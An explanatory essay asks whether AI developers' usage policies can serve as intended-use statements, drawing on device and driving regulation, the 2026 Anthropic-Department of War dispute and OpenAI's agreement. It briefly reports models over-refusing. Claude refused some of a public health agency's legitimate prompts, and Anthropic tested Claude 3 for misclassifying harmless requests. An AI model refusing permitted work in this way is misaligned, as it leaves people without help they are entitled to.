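# Do AI developers' usage policies work as statements of intended use?

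## What a usage policy is and what an intended-use statement is

A usage policy is an AI developer's binding list of what people may not do with its models, or may do only under certain conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and many other developers publish one, sometimes called an "acceptable use policy". Intended-use statements come from the older tradition of regulated engineering. The maker of a medical device or an automated vehicle uses one to state what the product is for and the conditions under which the maker has shown it to be safe.

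Whether a usage policy can serve as an AI developer's intended-use statement depends on what the company commits itself to in each document. The two are similar in that a company writes each about its own product, and each separates some uses from others. If the policy can serve this purpose, a developer could call its model safe when used as intended and cite the policy to define "intended".

### The usage policy in the contract

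The developer makes the model and writes the policy. A deployer, such as a bank that puts a chatbot in its app, builds a product on the model or uses the model in its own work. The end user types the questions. The policy applies to deployers and end users through the contracts that connect these parties.

The simplest case is a person with their own ChatGPT or Claude account. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), that person must follow the usage policies, and OpenAI may suspend or terminate the account if they don't. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the contract. They also define "Permitted Use" as use that complies with the terms, the policy and Anthropic's other rules. This differs from intended use because writing a poem, planning a holiday and learning chemistry can all be permitted whether or not Claude is good at them.

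Deployers sign a different contract, such as OpenAI's business agreement, whose May 2025 version lets the customer build the models into its own applications and offer those to end users. In return, the customer promises not to break OpenAI's policies or let its end users break them. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account. It also agrees to indemnify OpenAI, meaning to cover OpenAI's costs, when a third party brings a claim over the customer's application or over use that violated the agreement.

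Someone who uses the model only through a deployer's app may have no direct agreement with the developer, so the developer relies mostly on the deployer to hold that person to its policy. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms required the customer to make "reasonable efforts" to keep its end users within the policy. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including the end users of other companies' products that integrate Claude.

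Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often write usage restrictions into a copyright licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) covers the policies of 30 developers and counts 127 distinct restrictions. Twelve of those developers released the weights of their main models.

A usage policy lets a developer restrict access to its service. Anthropic monitors for violations and may warn a user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. In its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and it lets users appeal. Both companies can also change their policies. OpenAI's current version took effect on 20 November 2026.

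Developers promise much less about what their products are suitable for. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic called the policy a framework for how Claude "should and shouldn't be used", but most of the text is about how it shouldn't be used. The policy's stated aims are to prevent real-world harm and promote responsible use. On suitability, Anthropic says only that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases".

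The surrounding terms do not state an intended use either. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) analysed the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. None of the six providers clearly described what its service does or gave any assurance of quality. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclaim any warranty of "fitness for a particular purpose", the closest thing in ordinary contract law to a promise about intended use. OpenAI goes somewhat further in its business agreement, where it warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects "when used in accordance with this Agreement". That is a promise about performance, but the documentation defines what is promised, not the usage policy.

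Developers do describe their models in more positive terms, but they do so separately from their binding rules. A model card, the description that a developer publishes alongside a model, often lists intended and out-of-scope uses. Klyman points out, however, that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that developers' terms generally do not refer to them. He also distinguishes usage policies from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does, such as when it refuses a request, rather than what the user does.

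Until late 2022, OpenAI ran something closer to product-by-product approval. The changelog of its usage policies shows that it reviewed deployers' applications, and that an early version of the rules listed uses it would "almost always" approve. It stopped making deployers wait for approval in October 2022, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications and turned to monitoring for violations.

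### Intended use in devices and vehicles

In US device law, the intended use is the general purpose of a device. The indications for use are narrower and specify the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. DiMe's *Quick Guide on Intended Use and Indication for Use*, written for makers of digital health products, gives the example of EaseVRx, a virtual-reality system. Its intended use is behavioural therapy for patients with pain. Its indications cover only adults diagnosed with chronic lower-back pain, who use it at home, on prescription and alongside other treatment.

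The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent can include their statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, so a maker cannot fix a product's intended use through its choice of words alone.

EU law uses the term "intended purpose" for the use that a provider specifies, including its context and conditions. UK device law uses the same term. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, treats "intended use" and "intended purpose" as synonyms (ISO, 2019).

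The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, expects a software maker to cover four things: what the device does, which population it is for, who operates it and in what environment. MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023) works through an invented product that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in scans. The maker's first attempt describes software for monitoring "patients with diabetes". That is too broad, because the maker trained the algorithm only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes and never showed that it works for anyone else. The improved statement names:

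- optometrists trained on the software as the users
- stage 1 retinopathy as the target
- adults between 40 and 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes as the population
- particular scanners and operating-system versions as the environment.

It also commits the maker to software that catches at least 97% of true cases and correctly clears at least 88% of people without the disease.

In automated driving, the counterpart of an intended-use statement is the operational design domain. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in standard J3016 as the operating conditions for which a company specifically designed a driving system or feature. These conditions can include the environment, geography, time of day, and road and traffic characteristics, according to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). ASAM, an automotive standards association, gives the example of a motorway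 chauffeur system, whose domain might be a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only.

Under guidance from the University of York, the developer then has to demonstrate that the vehicle can drive safely inside the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. If it starts to rain, for example, the motorway chauffeur has to detect the rain and respond in one of these two ways.

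### Five features of an intended-use statement

The list below condenses the device and driving rules into five features that can serve as a test for usage policies. No regulator or standards body publishes this list.

1. The maker says positively what the product is for, who uses it and where. Exclusions can accompany this description (the eye-scanning software excludes people with type 1 diabetes), but they cannot replace it. If a maker leaves the population open, the MHRA assumes the largest population possible, and the maker then owes evidence for all of it.

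2. The statement rests on evidence gathered under the stated conditions. The MHRA illustrates the point with software that helps general practitioners detect gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. The maker's data came from one specialist centre, one type of ultrasound machine and specialist operators. More than 80% of the patients were women, and all were between 43 and 79. The maker has to run a new study with general practitioners and narrow the statement to patients between 45 and 75, which delays approval by two years. The University of York guidance applies the same logic to vehicles: a developer that cannot show enough safety within the domain may have to restrict the domain further.

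3. The maker may claim no more than the statement covers. Clinicians sometimes use a product for a purpose outside its approved labelling, a practice that goes by the name of off-label use. Under the US definition, a device maker does not take on a new intended use solely because it knows that clinicians do this. If evidence shows that the maker itself intends the unapproved use, however, the product can become misbranded, with civil or criminal penalties, as The National Law Review explains. The restriction therefore falls mainly on the seller. A usage policy mainly restricts the buyer.

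4. Extending the use takes new evidence. The maker of the gall bladder software plans a further study before it adds patients aged 18 to 45. According to MHRA's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices*, a maker that changes the purpose must update both the statement and the evidence behind it, and the change needs regulatory reassessment. A company further down the chain cannot avoid this by changing the purpose itself. Under ISO 14971, anyone who changes a device's intended use without acting for the original maker, and offers it under their own name, should count as the manufacturer of the modified device.

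5. The maker stays answerable for foreseeable use outside the statement. ISO defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". It can be deliberate or accidental, and the user can be a professional or a layperson. Makers have to document such misuse and take it into account in their risk management. This does not make them liable for everything a user might do. The Johner Institute, which writes on device regulation, contrasts foreseeable misuse with abnormal use, such as sabotage, or a hospital technician who disables the safety alarms on a respirator because they are distracting.

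Device law supports all five features directly. The driving rules fit them a little less closely, because an operational design domain mostly concerns conditions, evidence and what happens at the boundary, and has less to do with advertising.

Developers write their own usage policies, but that alone is not a fault. Device makers also draft their own intended-use statements, and Mobility Engineering's *New Best Practice Establishes Commonly Defined Terms, Conceptual Framework for ADS ODD* reports that vehicle manufacturers describe their own operational design domains. The difference is in what each must do afterwards, which shows most clearly when something is left unspecified. A device maker that leaves something unspecified must support a wider range of uses with evidence. People may generally go ahead with a use that an AI developer's policy does not mention, but the policy gives them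 no evidence that the model is fit for it.

General-purpose models make this harder, because nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot is for. But in regulated fields, makers of broad products still need evidence. The MHRA says that when software bundles several unrelated medical functions, the evidence must cover every one of them. In driving, only the highest level of automation has an unlimited domain, which iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* defines as being able to operate everywhere.

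### Three roles a usage policy might play

A usage policy could lack most of these features and still be useful. A developer, a court or a regulator might want it to serve three purposes.

One role is bounding claims. When a developer calls a model safe or aligned, the policy might specify the uses that claim covers, as an operational design domain does for a vehicle. This role depends most on the first four features, because limiting a claim to certain uses is informative only if there is evidence that the claim holds for them.

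Another is shifting responsibility to users. If a user breaks the rules and someone gets hurt, the developer may argue that the user is responsible. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently tended to make users responsible for correctness, safety and legal compliance. The fifth feature counts against this argument, because a device maker has to plan for predictable rule-breaking.

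The policy might also enable enforcement by giving the developer contractual grounds to monitor for certain conduct and cut off the people who engage in it. Enforcement requires rules clear enough to apply and some means of detecting breaches, but none of the five features.

A single clause can serve all of these purposes. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a medical diagnosis before it reaches the patient, and makes that person responsible for its accuracy. Suppose a start-up builds a symptom checker on Claude and employs no clinician. Anthropic could say that it never vouched for such a use, that the start-up must answer for any wrong diagnosis, and that Anthropic may suspend the start-up's access. The right to suspend access follows almost directly from the contract, but the other two claims need more support. To say what it does vouch for, Anthropic would need evidence about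 diagnoses that a clinician has reviewed. And a patient who never signed the contract may have little reason to accept how it divides the blame.

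## Why developers restrict a use: unfitness, law, morality and business

An indication for use rests only on evidence that the product works safely for the stated purpose. When the maker of the eye-scanning software leaves people with type 1 diabetes out of the indication, a buyer can infer that the maker has not shown that the software works for them.

A developer's usage policy may restrict a use because the model is not reliable enough for it, because the use is illegal, because the developer thinks it is wrong, or because it would harm the developer's interests. Only a restriction based on unreliability is a statement about what the product is fit for.

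Developers seldom give a reason for each clause, but asking whether a more reliable model would justify lifting the restriction helps to identify the reason. "More reliable" here means better at doing what the user asks, with fewer errors and unwanted side effects. The clause reflects a limit of the product if such a model would remove the case for the restriction, and has another basis if the case would stay the same or become stronger.

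Anthropic bans the use of Claude for human trafficking and for designing biological weapons. A Claude that never made mistakes would be more useful for both, so better performance gives no reason to lift the bans. These are safety clauses, but the harm they are meant to prevent comes from a model that works well.

Anthropic's rules for hardware, by contrast, make sense as protection against the model's errors. When Claude controls equipment that could injure someone and no human approves each action, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time. Limits on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment or from a controller independent of the model. Household devices are exempt if the worst they can cause is discomfort or inconvenience. Good evidence that the model's errors had become very rare would weaken the case for these rules.

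Some clauses have more than one reason. OpenAI bans tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A more reliable model would reduce the worry about bad advice, but the licensing laws would still apply. Rules on human review also have more than one reason. Anthropic wants a qualified person to "remain accountable" for decisions about someone's job or housing, and a company could reasonably want that however accurate the software was.

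### Model training, cruelty and campaigning

OpenAI's policy forbids customers from using its models or their outputs to train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The ban covers training data, scores and rankings used as feedback, and practice environments where models learn by trial and error. It applies even to someone who prepares this material but doesn't train the model. OpenAI gives the safety reason that training on its outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards.

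Unfitness doesn't explain OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to train competing models, because a more reliable model would have more capability to transfer. That leaves safety and business as possible reasons, and the clause's scope fits business better. It covers a competitor with excellent safeguards but may not cover someone who trains a dangerous, narrow model that doesn't compete with OpenAI, although other clauses might. The safety concern can still be sincere, since copying a model's abilities without its safeguards is a real risk, but a clause written only to address that risk would depend on the new model's safeguards. Anthropic's equivalent requires prior authorisation to train any AI model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic gives no separate reason for this rule and lists it with platform abuses such as using stolen payment methods and unauthorised resale.

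Anthropic also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", a restriction with no equivalent in an indication for use. Making the models more reliable would not make this behaviour more acceptable. The clause doesn't depend on a law, and it has no obvious commercial purpose. A moral reason seems most likely, though the policy doesn't give one. Anthropic might think that the models could have interests, or that cruelty is bad for the people who practise it.

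OpenAI and Anthropic now have different rules on political campaigns. OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying in the same line of its policy as election interference. Anthropic used to bar "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", but the version of its policy in force since 12 November 2026 omits that rule, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Anthropic still prohibits deceptive conduct, such as automated calls that conceal their artificial origin, fabricated statements by candidates and false information about how to vote. A campaign that wants to send truthful leaflets tailored to different voters may be able to use Claude, while OpenAI's policy appears to rule out using its models.

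The difference between these clauses does not appear to come from a difference in what the models can do, since neither policy mentions one. The case for OpenAI's ban would also be stronger if its models were better at persuading voters. OpenAI places the ban under a moral principle, that people should be able to make decisions about their lives and communities, but a business interest in staying out of partisan disputes could have led to the same wording. Anthropic published its change five weeks before it took effect, whereas a device maker would have needed new evidence before making a similar change.

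### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The fullest record of a developer's reasons comes from Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense. The failed negotiations were about whether the department would accept a ban on two uses of Claude. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's note for government contractors, describes the negotiations as "concerning the intended use" of Claude, though this is not the regulatory sense of the term.

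According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 the Department's usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

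In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

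Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for the limit on autonomous weapons was unfitness. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. That objection would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A device maker could give much the same reason for excluding a use.

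The surveillance limit also rested partly on performance, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But Anthropic also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It told the public that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A more reliable model might stop the accidental over-collection, but it would also make mass surveillance cheaper and more thorough, strengthening the rights objection.

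Anthropic sometimes described its limits on weapons and surveillance as matters of readiness. The court's order, drawing on Anthropic's evidence, describes the usage policy as covering "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Lack of readiness explains the weapons limit well and the surveillance limit less well, but it can't explain the clauses on cruelty or on training other models. Anthropic also told the court that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so it might not have lifted even the weapons ban as soon as Claude passed a reliability test.

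A lack of evidence that Claude was safe in autonomous weapons would be enough to make Anthropic's position resemble a medical device's indication for use, even without proof that Claude would fail. But clinicians can still use a device off-label, whereas Anthropic wanted the Department to promise not to use Claude in this way. If Anthropic had only wanted to avoid vouching for Claude in autonomous weapons, it could have said so in its documentation and signed an "any lawful use" contract.

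That demand needs a further reason, such as the risk to other people. A weapon might mistakenly kill people who have no say in whether the buyer follows the documentation, and a supplier may not want to take part in that risk.

#### The government's case

The Department held that the law should set the limits on military operations, and that a supplier should not add its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael listed what the Department saw as growing risks, including Anthropic's insistence on terms that went beyond what the law required and its criticism of the Department in the press.

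Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which he wrote raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

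One can support "any lawful use" without thinking that Anthropic acted in bad faith. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, points to the "operational uncertainty" when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. An officer who has to work out whether a lawful operation meets a company's definition of "mass surveillance" could lose time and might get the answer wrong. Elected governments, unlike Anthropic, also answer to voters for how they use force.

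According to Lawfare's summary of the government's account, the guardrails expressed the company's "private view of morality". This describes the surveillance limit better than the weapons limit. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets, that is a problem for a commander whatever Anthropic's morals are. The Department could still reply that it has its own process for judging fitness, because its Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification, validation and testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. On that view, Anthropic should report what it knows about Claude's failures and leave the decision to the Department.

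#### The rulings and what happens next

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not meet that definition. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. The usage restrictions were a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Lin also accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

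The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September under a broader 2018 law on supply chain security. The AI news site Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion at length in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). By two votes to one, the judges held that the law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, and that no bad motive is necessary because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot stay on old versions forever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

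Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

Neither ruling depended on whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On the majority's reading of the 2018 law, a supplier's reason for restricting a use also doesn't matter, whether it expects its product to fail or disapproves of the use. An AI developer that refuses a military use because it has good evidence that its model is unfit therefore gets no special protection under that law. Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the Department could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

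On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably hear it, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law remains in place in the meantime. After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The Department had also begun to replace Claude, and Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that it was preparing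 to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

### OpenAI's agreement and principles

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely match the limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

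The contract uses the Department's preferred wording, allowing "all lawful purposes". One clause prohibits using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so that later changes would not loosen the limits. On 2 March the two sides added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI said the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

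On paper, OpenAI's weapons clause follows existing law, while Anthropic's ban applied regardless of what the law allowed. But OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce because it provides the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems and has security-cleared staff involved. It says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement does not allow. That argument holds only if no such weapon could rely on a network connection. Even so, a condition on where the model runs is closer to a vehicle's operational design domain than a bare ban is.

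OpenAI has since written its national security principles into its usage policy. The 2025 version already required OpenAI's review and approval for national security and intelligence uses, and the current version adds law enforcement. Under the principles, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, attempts to evade the law and oversight, or any high-stakes decision or use of force that lacks appropriate human judgment and accountability.

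The principles are more permissive about weapons than the February red line seemed. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", and a human does not have to decide on every action, but humans must make informed decisions about the type of target, duration, geographical area and other constraints on the system. These constraints resemble the conditions in a vehicle's operational design domain, except that the vehicle's developer sets and tests those conditions in advance.

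The principles also require AI to be "reliable enough for the purpose", and OpenAI ties its list of unsupported uses to its current understanding of the technology's capabilities, risks and safeguards. But the list also rests on views about democracy and accountability. Even if a future model could decide more accurately than any official whether someone meets the legal standard for arrest, the principles would still require a human to make that decision, because the person arrested is owed someone who can answer for it. OpenAI also attributes its change of approach partly to "the global threat environment". A more dangerous world may be a good reason to accept more risk, but it does not make the model more reliable.

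### What exceptions for governments imply

Both companies reserve the right to make exceptions. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers to fit the customer's "public mission and legal authorities", if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each approval covers only that partner, use and set of conditions.

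A restriction may be about fitness even if the developer makes an exception for one customer. Whether a device is safe can also depend on who uses it, which is why the eye-scanning software is for trained optometrists only. In a comparable case in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to enable a use appropriate to the agency's "mission and expertise". An expert in infectious disease is better able than most people to notice a wrong answer, so the user's expertise is relevant to whether the model is fit for the job.

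Anthropic's general policy forbids breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission, while the Department's version permitted offensive cyber operations. This exception makes sense if the general ban is about crime and harm to others, because a government may have legal powers that a private customer lacks. Those powers do not improve Claude's code, so if the ban were about fitness, Anthropic would need evidence that Claude works well enough in military cyber operations. Having a separate version for national security customers, Claude Gov, could help provide this evidence, since the Department and cloud providers test each new model before approving it for operational use.

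A developer can therefore base a negotiated limit on a finding about the product, but the finding has to come from outside the negotiation. When a limit changes, new test results, a different model, better-trained users or narrower conditions could justify a new view of fitness, but a larger contract, a deadline or a customer's objection could not. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions during the talks with the Department. Unless it had new evidence about Claude, those restrictions were probably not based on findings of unfitness.

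The two limits it kept are stronger candidates, since Anthropic accepted large losses rather than drop them. But companies also hold firm on moral principles, so we can't tell from its refusal which kind of reason mattered more. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the red lines. If that limit was the one on weapons, a phone call could not have made Claude more reliable. The call might have let Anthropic judge whether Claude could handle the particular situation, but a device maker would have made that judgment before the sale and written the conditions into its statement of intended use.

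## Whether usage policies bound claims about safety and alignment

A developer that calls its model safe will sooner or later hear about someone the model has harmed. It could reply that the user was breaking the usage policy, and that its claim of safety never covered such a use. This reply uses the policy to bound the claim, and it needs three premises:

1. A claim that a model is safe holds only under stated conditions.
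2. The usage policy states those conditions.
3. The developer gathered its evidence under the same conditions.

If all of them are true, the claim covers the uses that the policy permits and no others.

A developer could make the same argument about alignment. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits people have given it. Unlike a safety claim, which is about harm regardless of who initiates it, an alignment claim is about what the model itself does.

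### Whether safety depends on the conditions of use

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying the context in which people use it. For example, a phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails, including legitimate marketing. Disinformation raises the same problem, because a model that produced only true statements could still summarise real news stories for someone who later adds a misleading context.

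Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They make an exception for AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they consider it important to train models to refuse such requests. They also agree that it makes sense to study the models themselves when people rely too much on flawed models for medical or legal advice.

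Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, reaches a similar view from safety engineering and proposes that AI developers borrow the concept of an operational design domain from automated driving. Most AI audits examine a system's general properties without specifying where it will operate. Khlaaf argues that this has made the risk of general-purpose models impossible to assess, because they have too many applications, each with its own hazards.

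Khlaaf's remedy is a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The assessor first records the application, the people who use the system or are affected by it, the interfaces through which it takes in data and acts, the protected groups it might harm, and the assets at stake. The assessor then identifies hazards within those limits and rates each by its probability and severity. Aviation regulators already work in a similar way, certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than vehicles in general. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, extend the point to every safety case, the structured argument engineers make to show that a system is safe enough. They write that each safety case should describe the domain and the environmental constraints in which people expect the system to operate.

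Writing down the conditions under which a model should be used doesn't change how often it fails, but it does change what a buyer can reasonably conclude from the developer's safety claim. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a metal rod that meets a safety standard for use in a car. If the standard didn't exist, the same rod would make the car exactly as safe, but the commenter thinks using it would be foolish, which seems right.

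A more serious objection is that it is hard to list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. A claim restricted to listed uses would leave out much of what people do with the model, so the developer may have to make the model itself safe for whatever people are likely to ask. Cullen (2024) takes a moderate position along these lines in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, holding that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

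Khlaaf answers that insisting on evaluating these models for all conceivable tasks first would go against established safety practice. This is a good reason to begin with particular uses, but it doesn't settle what a developer should say about the other uses of a product already on sale.

The objection is right that some properties have to hold in every use. No customer would accept a coding assistant that attacks strangers' computers, whatever they used it for. But even a claim that a model won't do this needs conditions. A model that can only write text in a chat window can't attack a computer directly, while one with internet access and several days to work might. The most important conditions here are which tools the model has, how long it works alone and who is watching. The customer's purpose matters less. So the premise that such claims need stated conditions still holds, but a list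 of permitted and prohibited purposes will cover only some of those conditions.

Khlaaf also warns against treating alignment as a kind of safety. In engineering, a requirement describes what a system should do to meet people's needs, and alignment with human values is one requirement among others. Safety means preventing harm, including harm from a system that does what its makers intended. Suppose a hospital asks a model to shorten its waiting list and the model does so by the agreed method. If that method overlooks a rare and urgent condition, patients can die even though the model behaved as intended. A developer therefore can't establish that a permitted use is safe just by showing that the model is aligned.

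### Where developers state what a model is for

Anthropic's usage policy doesn't identify any combination of task, users and setting for which Anthropic has shown that Claude works. The closest it comes to a positive description of intended use is its list of activities that need no human reviewer because they don't count as high-risk recommendations. For example, a business can use Claude without a human reviewer to explain what a law says or how a treatment works, as long as it doesn't apply the information to someone's own circumstances.

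A different exemption suggests that this list isn't evidence of Claude's reliability at these tasks. Where the law permits, Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim. Claude could misread the file just as easily when approving a claim as when denying one, but a mistaken approval doesn't harm the claimant. The exemption reflects whom an error would harm, and the insurer can't infer from it how often errors happen.

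Developers mostly describe what their models are for in model cards, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each card to name the model's main intended uses and users, list out-of-scope uses, and report test results separately for different groups of people. One of their sample cards covers a smile detector meant for uses such as finding photos of smiling people. It is unsuitable for detecting emotions because the people who labelled the pictures judged physical appearance, not underlying feeling. This is close to an indication for use, because the exclusion follows from a known limit of the data.

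Cards for general-purpose models have kept the headings, but the entries under them tend to be much broader. Meta's 2024 card for Llama 3, an open-weight model, gave the intended use as commercial and research use in English, with the versions trained to follow instructions meant for assistant-like chat. The out-of-scope uses were anything illegal, anything that Meta's acceptable use policy or licence prohibited, and use in languages other than English. The language limit helps a buyer in Portugal judge whether the model is fit for the job. The reference to the acceptable use policy doesn't help with that, because the policy is a list of prohibitions.

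Microsoft's transparency notes, which accompany its AI services, go further. The note for its Azure OpenAI service has listed intended uses such as summarising documents, searching a company's material and generating code. In the note, Microsoft has also advised customers against letting people generate content on any topic they like. It based this advice on how the product behaves, saying that such use is more likely to produce offensive or harmful text. But "summarising documents" is a much looser description than the MHRA would accept for a medical device. It doesn't specify whose documents they are, who reads the summaries or how many errors are tolerable.

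The US government has asked for something like an intended-use statement. Klyman notes that the voluntary commitments leading AI companies made to the White House call for public reports on "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and on the limitations that affect them. A report that named an appropriate domain and gave the known limitations within it would be a fair start on such a statement.

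Because developers keep these descriptions separate from the binding rules, the two can cover different uses. A developer might list a use as out of scope in the card but still permit it under the policy. If someone then gets hurt, "safe when used as intended" could refer either to the uses described in the card or to those permitted by the policy. A developer could fix this by defining permitted use by reference to the card, but the card would then have to be precise enough for a customer to follow.

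### What safety tests measure

Developers have built their usage policies into training and testing for years. Klyman gives several examples from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI reported that it had removed some policy-violating content from GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. Meta trained Llama 2 on human judgments of its answers, partly to reduce risks that correspond to the prohibitions in its licence. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 refused harmless requests because it misclassified them as violations.

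Zeng, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, *AIR-Bench 2024*, from 16 company policies and eight government regulations. They broke these down into 314 narrow categories of risk, wrote 5,694 matching prompts and measured how often 22 language models refused them. A high score meant that a model usually declined to help with things that companies or governments had already ruled out.

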